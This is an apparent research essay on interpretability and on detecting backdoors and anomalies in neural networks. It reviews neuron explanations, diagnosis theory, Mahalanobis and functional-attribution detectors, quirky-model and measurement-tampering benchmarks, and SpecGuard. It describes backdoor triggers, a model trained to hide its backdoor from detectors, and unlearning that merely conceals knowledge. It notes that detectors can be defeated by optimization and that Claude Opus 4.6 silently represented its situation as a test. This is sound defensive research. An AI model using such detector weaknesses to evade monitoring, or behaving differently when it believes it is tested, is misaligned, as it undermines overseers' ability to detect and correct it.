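A part's model must also hold outside the cases used to derive it. For a neuron, a model of what it contributes meets this requirement better than a model of what activates it. In a language model, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. In work at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases, and that its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

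One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A researcher would count two unrelated functions when classifying the neuron by what activates it, but only one when classifying it by what it contributes. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so a researcher who relied on that description would miss the neuron's most consistent property.

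The conditions under which a neuron becomes active are harder to determine, because researchers learn them from samples of text. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "tornado" mode. A description based on a sample without tornadoes would fail on text about them. inneratom-ai found another dependence on context in two mixture-of-experts models. Neurons there looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the model sends to their expert, and much of that selectivity came from this sorting.

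testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers originally wanted interpretability partly in order to anticipate new behavior in unexpected situations. A description that holds only on familiar text is least reliable there, and an input with a backdoor's trigger is such a situation.

### Parts that overlap and fill in for each other

Suppose three neurons each add 3 points to the score for "Paris," and the network answers "Paris" whenever the total is at least 5. Normally the total is 9. Switching off one neuron leaves 6, so the answer doesn't change, and a researcher who tests the neurons one at a time concludes that none matters. Switching off any two leaves 3, and the answer changes.

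Any two of the three neurons are enough to produce the answer "Paris," but one alone is not. The network therefore has three equally small "circuits" for "Paris." Any two of these circuits share a neuron, and nothing in the network makes one circuit the right one.

Suppose there is also a fourth neuron that contributes 3 points only when the other three total less than 5. It is inactive on ordinary inputs, so it appears on no list of active parts. When a researcher switches off two of the others, the fourth neuron activates, the total is 6, and the answer stays the same. A circuit may also have a backup like this, but its design would show it.

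Shone and Dunlap found that real facts are similarly spread out. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can still understand how the network recalls it, but removing single neurons won't find all the parts involved.

### Is the network wrong, or the explanation?

De Kleer and Williams distinguish two tasks that start from a difference between a model and the thing it describes. In troubleshooting, engineers presume the model is right, so a difference means some part has malfunctioned. In theory formation, scientists presume the thing is right and change the model to match it.

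If a multiplier turns 2 and 3 into 5, the technician doesn't revise arithmetic. If the Colorado neuron becomes active on a report of a tornado in Kansas, nobody should conclude that the neuron is broken, because its description was incomplete. An explanation of a network is a theory that researchers have fitted to the network, so when the two disagree, the explanation may be at fault. (De Kleer and Williams don't discuss networks, and the application to them is analytical.)

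Anomaly detection mixes the two tasks. The explanation is a fitted theory, but a mismatch is used as information about the new input, much as a technician uses a wrong output as information about the device. That is reasonable only if the explanation rarely fails on ordinary inputs. If it consists of 1,000 descriptions that each hold on 99.9 percent of ordinary inputs and fail independently, all 1,000 hold together on only 37 percent of ordinary inputs. For 286,000 such descriptions to hold together on 99 percent of ordinary inputs, each could fail on no more than about one input in 28 million. A usable detector would have to tolerate some failures and identify which ones matter.

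GDE's method can be applied to theories as well as devices. De Kleer and Williams let the "constituents" of a model include processes and even steps in an argument, and they mention a faulty scientific hypothesis as something to diagnose. We can therefore attach a normality assumption to each claim in an explanation:

1. This neuron is active only on text about Colorado.
2. The network names Denver only when this neuron is active.

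Given a passage about a tornado in Kansas, the network names Denver. The two claims form a conflict because at least one of them must be false, and reading the neuron shows which. If the neuron is active, the first claim is false and the second may still be true.

That successfully diagnoses the explanation, but it doesn't answer the owner's question. The neuron may have a harmless response to "tornado" that nobody had noticed, or an attacker may have trained the network to treat the word as a trigger, and both would produce the same reading. For a multiplier, finding the false claim would have been enough, because failing to multiply correctly is itself a fault.

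An explanation can also fit well when there is nothing to explain. In a 2009 demonstration, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without correcting for the thousands of comparisons in their analysis, they found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

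Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. They also ask whether the data could single out one explanation. In the "Paris" example the data could not, because the three circuits account for the answer equally well.

### Diagnosis without a parts list

The "components" in Reiter's theory don't have to be physical. He shows that an existing model of medical diagnosis fits his definitions if each component is a disease and its normality assumption is that the patient doesn't have it. If only a cold or influenza can cause a cough, a cough gives the conflict {cold, influenza}, because the patient can't be free of both. The theory requires a list of things that might be wrong, and a list of parts is one way to get it.

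*A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, by Alban Grastien, Patrik Haslum and Sylvie Thiébaux, relaxes this requirement further. A hypothesis can be any account of what went wrong, not only a set of faulty components, as long as an ordering makes some accounts preferable to others. Counting the faults or listing them in order separates a valve that sticks once from one that sticks twice, even though the set of faulty parts is {valve} in both cases. Because faults can repeat, there may be infinitely many hypotheses, so a program has to test them in groups instead of one by one. A conflict rules out many hypotheses at once, such as every history with fewer than two faults.

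Applied to a network, this theory would not need parts, but it would still need hypotheses and a model that can contradict them. The network's exact arithmetic can't be that model, because it is consistent with whatever the network does. The usual explanation of the network's behavior can be, but if it is treated as a single assumption, it can only flag an anomaly, not locate it. Locating the anomaly requires dividing the explanation into pieces, so Christiano's requirement that reasons resemble terms in a sum is relevant here.

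Some researchers localize a fault by using another network in place of a design. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model, one given further training, with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had backdoors and other deliberately trained behaviors, and the neurons helped an auditor find what the further training had hidden. The original model supplies a list of units and an expected value for each, so a difference can be traced to a specific unit. The comparison can't reveal a flaw that was already in the original.

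The same comparison showed why some repairs fail. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge behind backdoor-like mechanisms instead of removing it.

Another approach skips the units altogether. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked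 their findings by independent methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully breaking networks down into understandable components. It now favors work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the root causes of bad behavior. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Lindsey's reasons include urgency, since newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The change is therefore only weak evidence that a full list of components can't be found.

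The Alignment Research Center still hopes to find structure in the weights, but it wants to start earlier, by monitoring training. It plans to detect each piece of structure as training adds it and use the pieces to improve estimates of how the network will behave. The plan doesn't require a person to name each piece. It would at least produce a record while the network is taking shape, just as an engineer lists a circuit's parts while designing it.

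## What tests of anomaly detectors on networks have found

Christiano's rule for flagging an input needs a usual explanation, divided into reasons with known shares. Nobody has such an explanation for a language model, so researchers have built detectors that use statistics instead. A detector learns which activations, or other numbers from a run of the network, are typical on the trusted set, and scores a new input by how far its numbers are from typical. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), for example, fits such a detector to the way activations change from layer to layer on a small clean dataset, and uses separate clean inputs to set the alarm threshold.

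A new topic or a harder question can also change these numbers. A detector that would otherwise miss a change of mechanism may therefore do well in a test because the normal and anomalous inputs differ in some obvious way.

### Distance from typical activations

A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(*x*) = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)].

Here *x* is the list of activations for the new input, and μ is the average of these lists over the trusted set. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. With a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations between *x* and the average.

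Suppose a detector uses two activations, *a* and *b*. On the trusted set, each has average 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

D² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36.

An input with activations (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, and an input with (2, −2) has a distance of 6.3. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, and 2 and −2 are equally common values. The second input scores higher because the two activations rarely have opposite signs. The formula accounts only for relationships between pairs of activations, so it would miss the earlier example in which only the product of three activations was abnormal.

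Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. If two anomalies score 5 and 3 and two normal inputs score 4 and 1, the anomaly scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

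A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of normal inputs score above every anomaly and the other 99 percent score below every anomaly. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch an anomaly also flags at least 1 percent of normal inputs.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tested many anomaly scores on "quirky" language models. They trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer truthfully when a question names Alice and by a faulty rule when it names Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and whether one statement follows from another. In the addition task, as Keenan and colleagues describe it, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model should call "12 + 14 = 36" true for Bob. The detector must flag the questions that name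 Bob, including those where his rule gives the right answer.

In the first version of this test, every normal question mentioned Alice and every anomalous one mentioned Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking the name. EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with other names, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated an anomaly. The change made detection harder on most tasks, and much harder on some, which supports the suspicion that earlier detectors had relied on the name.

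Some detectors used activations. Others used attribution features, which estimate how much removing a particular part of the network's calculation would change the answer. "Online" detectors learned only from the trusted set, while "offline" detectors also learned from the whole batch of unlabeled test questions. The table gives AUROCs for the online detectors on six of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
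|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Across all tasks, the best online detector averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The best offline detector averaged 0.94 and 0.79.

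Some of the figures for Llama are low because the model never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the science and statement tasks, so there was no quirk to detect. It did learn the quirk on the population and sentiment tasks, but no online detector worked well on either.

One reason is that the detectors were less varied than their names suggest. The Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with those of another activation-based method and at 0.99 with a count of unfamiliar sparse autoencoder features. Nearly all of these methods work only when the average activations for Alice and Bob are far apart relative to the spread within each group. Mistral had a strong quirk on sentiment, but in EleutherAI's plots, its middle-layer activations for true and false answers are separate, while those for Alice and Bob are not.

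Another reason is that the hard questions could look abnormal even when the model answered them normally. In the science task, the answer was "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy examples and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones, so a hard question differed sharply from the trusted set even without Bob. Johnston and colleagues did not intend such an extreme shift, but the owner of a real network could easily face one.

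The most encouraging result for the mechanistic idea comes from questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer. The best offline detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on these questions for Mistral, so it didn't rely on the answer being wrong. It may still have relied on the names, because the model has to recognize a name as Bob-like before it applies Bob's rule, and its activations will reflect that recognition.

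Mistral's results on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) strengthen this doubt. The model barely learned to answer differently for Bob, yet the online detectors had an average AUROC of 0.88 and a best of 0.999. They were probably separating the two groups of names, since the answers differed little.

EleutherAI's research update on Mistral adds several negative results. A probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as input) trained to distinguish misconceptions from facts averaged only 0.64. A score based on how much rephrasing a question changed the model's answer averaged 0.51. Combining features did not help much. On the statement task, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.91 with attribution features and 0.57 with activations, but 0.47 with both in one list, which is worse than guessing.

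The same researchers tried activation distance on images altered to fool an image classifier. The AUROC was about 0.8 for a standard classifier and no better than chance for one designed to resist such images. More generally, anyone who can optimize against a score based on activations can defeat it.

### Trusted examples as the explanation

Keenan and colleagues replaced activation distance with functional attribution, which measures how far the network's behavior on trusted examples accounts for its behavior on a new input. The method has four steps:

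1. Record the network's own answer to each trusted example and to the new input. The correct answers aren't needed.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the network. Each copy comes from a small, partly random change to the weights, which keeps them close to the originals and keeps the network good at ordinary examples.
3. For each copy and each input, measure the loss on the original answer. The loss is high if the copy now considers that answer unlikely.
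4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and average the results. A low average indicates an anomaly.

If two airplane pictures both depend on the same wing detector, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. A picture that the network calls an airplane because of a trigger depends on other weights, so its loss should rise and fall separately. Some invented numbers for four copies illustrate this:

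| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| Ordinary new airplane | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Picture with the trigger | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

This is closer to Christiano's proposal than activation distance is, because it relates the new output to the sources of normal outputs. But a correlation of 0.6 doesn't mean the usual reasons explain 60 percent of the output, so the correlation can't be used as the share that Christiano's rule requires.

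Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor must depend mainly on changes to the weights that hardly affect ordinary answers, because otherwise the owner would notice a loss of accuracy. They tested this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyze completely. For ordinary images, 208 directions of change in the weights accounted for 90 percent of the network's sensitivity, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. Their condition for successful detection is that a certain quantity exceeds 1, and its value here was 1.15. This supports their argument, but by a small margin, and large networks may behave differently.

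### Detection rates on backdoors

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of networks with backdoors, and covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The measure adds 1 to the drop in the attack's success rate, subtracts the drop in accuracy on clean images, and halves the result. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and cutting an attack's success rate from 100 to 10 percent while losing 4 points of accuracy scores 0.93.

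On networks where attackers had altered 5 percent of the training images, the best online version of functional attribution scored 0.93 on average, and the best of seven earlier defenses scored 0.83. With only 0.1 percent altered, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues gave each detector the threshold that produced its highest score, which an operator without labeled attacks couldn't do.

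The test paired each triggered image with its clean original, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the results. But the trigger still changes the image, and the method also responds to images that are merely unfamiliar. In a separate test without backdoors, a modified version of the method detected images very unlike the network's training data with an AUROC of about 0.90.

The language-model tests used versions of Gemma 2 2B trained to reply with a fixed hostile sentence whenever a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer. A third model was trained in a way meant to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors. The table gives the AUROCs.

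| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, early in training | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Simple tag, after more training | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Hidden from activation-based detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These impressive figures can't show that the method distinguishes two mechanisms behind the same output, because the test counted a triggered prompt only if the model gave the hostile reply, and a clean prompt only if it didn't. A text search for the hostile sentence would also have scored 1.00. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own reply, so a three-word insult and a helpful answer might produce different losses whatever mechanism produced the replies.

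Their test on quirky addition avoids this problem, because the model answers only "true" or "false" for both characters. An offline version of the method separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but the trusted set contained only Alice, the prompts included the names, and the test questions were no harder than the training ones. EleutherAI's researchers had also reached a score of 1.00 on addition with plain Mahalanobis distance, using new names and harder questions.

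The method is slow because it runs every input through each altered copy. On one H100, a high-end AI processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using the slower one only on the inputs that the fast one flags.

The trusted set can be small: in one image test, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. But it has to be fairly clean. When 5 percent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the basic version of the detector and from 0.997 to 0.88 for a version that compares images class by class. A different trigger in the trusted set made almost no difference.

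### Predicting tampered measurements

An older benchmark, from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), is closer to the diamond-in-the-vault example. It has four datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred, and a network learns to predict the measurements from a text. In the trusted set, the measurements are always right. In the other data, they sometimes all indicate that the outcome occurred when it did not, and a detector must distinguish these cases from real successes.

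In the diamond dataset, each text is a short computer program. A vault starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" take actions, and three measurements check the vault's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond." In one fake success, the protector alters the shine and word measurements, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. The other datasets contain altered passages of text, functions that may pass their tests without being correct, and stories about an AI that must meet a profit target.

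The most successful method learns from examples of failed tampering. If someone alters only two of the three measurements, the results disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognize such cases from the predictor's activations, then applied it to cases where all the measurements looked good. This worked well on the diamond programs and fairly well on the stories. On the functions, no method performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the true answers. That dataset contains no strong evidence of failed tampering, and the predictor also predicted its measurements poorly.

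Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran the probe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and got AUROCs of 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. The earlier figures were 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that the improvement comes from chance differences in training, and they caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond programs without using any of the untrusted measurements, but it did worse than the probe on the stories. ACE trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted set, where "the diamond is there" and "the measurements look good" are always both true or both false. It then looks for new inputs on which the classifiers already tend to disagree, and trains them to disagree there more confidently. GDE similarly gives priority to measuring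 a wire where the diagnoses' predictions differ, though Daniels and colleagues don't make this comparison.

These results show that a predictor's activations can contain usable information about tampering. However, the inputs also differ plainly, because a fake success in the diamond dataset contains code that interferes with a measurement. Roger and colleagues excluded every case from the diamond test where the diamond was safe but a measurement would have looked good even if the diamond had been missing. A detector could therefore do well by recognizing tampering code, without any information about the diamond. The stories are a better control, since some of the honest plans involve hacking or forgery to make a real profit.

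### Comparing a model with a clean one

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, September 2026) uses the rate at which a large language model accepts a smaller model's proposals, instead of activations, to detect anomalies. Pairing the two models is a common way to speed up text generation. The small draft model proposes the next few words, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. If the draft model is clean and a trigger changes the large model's behavior, the acceptance rate should change, usually downward.

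For a single word, the acceptance rate is the sum, over all possible words, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose the draft model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the large model normally gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The rate is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If a trigger changes the large model's probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the rate falls to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

Wen and colleagues report that their detector works well on four kinds of backdoor in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They tested each prompt with and without its trigger, so that the content was otherwise the same. The detector uses acceptance decisions that their service already calculates, so it needs almost no extra computation.

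But a test based on the acceptance rate can detect a new mechanism only if the output changes. If the large model gave "yes" its usual probability of 0.6 for a new reason, the acceptance rate would still be 0.9. In Christiano's diamond theft example, the output likewise stays the same while the reason for it changes.

*TMT* (2026) studies backdoors in models that control robots from images and instructions. It notes that an attack may consist of actions that each look plausible but serve the wrong goal. Harmless behavior can also look unusual when the task is unfamiliar, so the paper tests detectors on tasks that were not in the data used to fit them. The image and language tests of functional attribution lack this control.

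### A score without suspects

None of these scores has a counterpart to a conflict or a minimal diagnosis. A conflict is a set of parts that can't all be normal, and without one there is no way to calculate a minimal diagnosis. In the example with two activations, nothing in the network's design rules out the pair (2, −2), so neither unit has to be faulty. The pair may look like a conflict because the values are implausible together and ignoring either one leaves an ordinary value, but it was only rare on the trusted set.

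Some researchers locate causes, but they start with more information. The program CALI, from Suhr and colleagues, requires a causal graph. EleutherAI's researchers replaced activations from Alice prompts with those from otherwise identical Bob prompts, and found a connection between two late layers of Mistral that plays a large part in switching between Alice's and Bob's answers on several tasks. A network's owner who has not yet seen an anomaly has no such pairs of prompts to compare.
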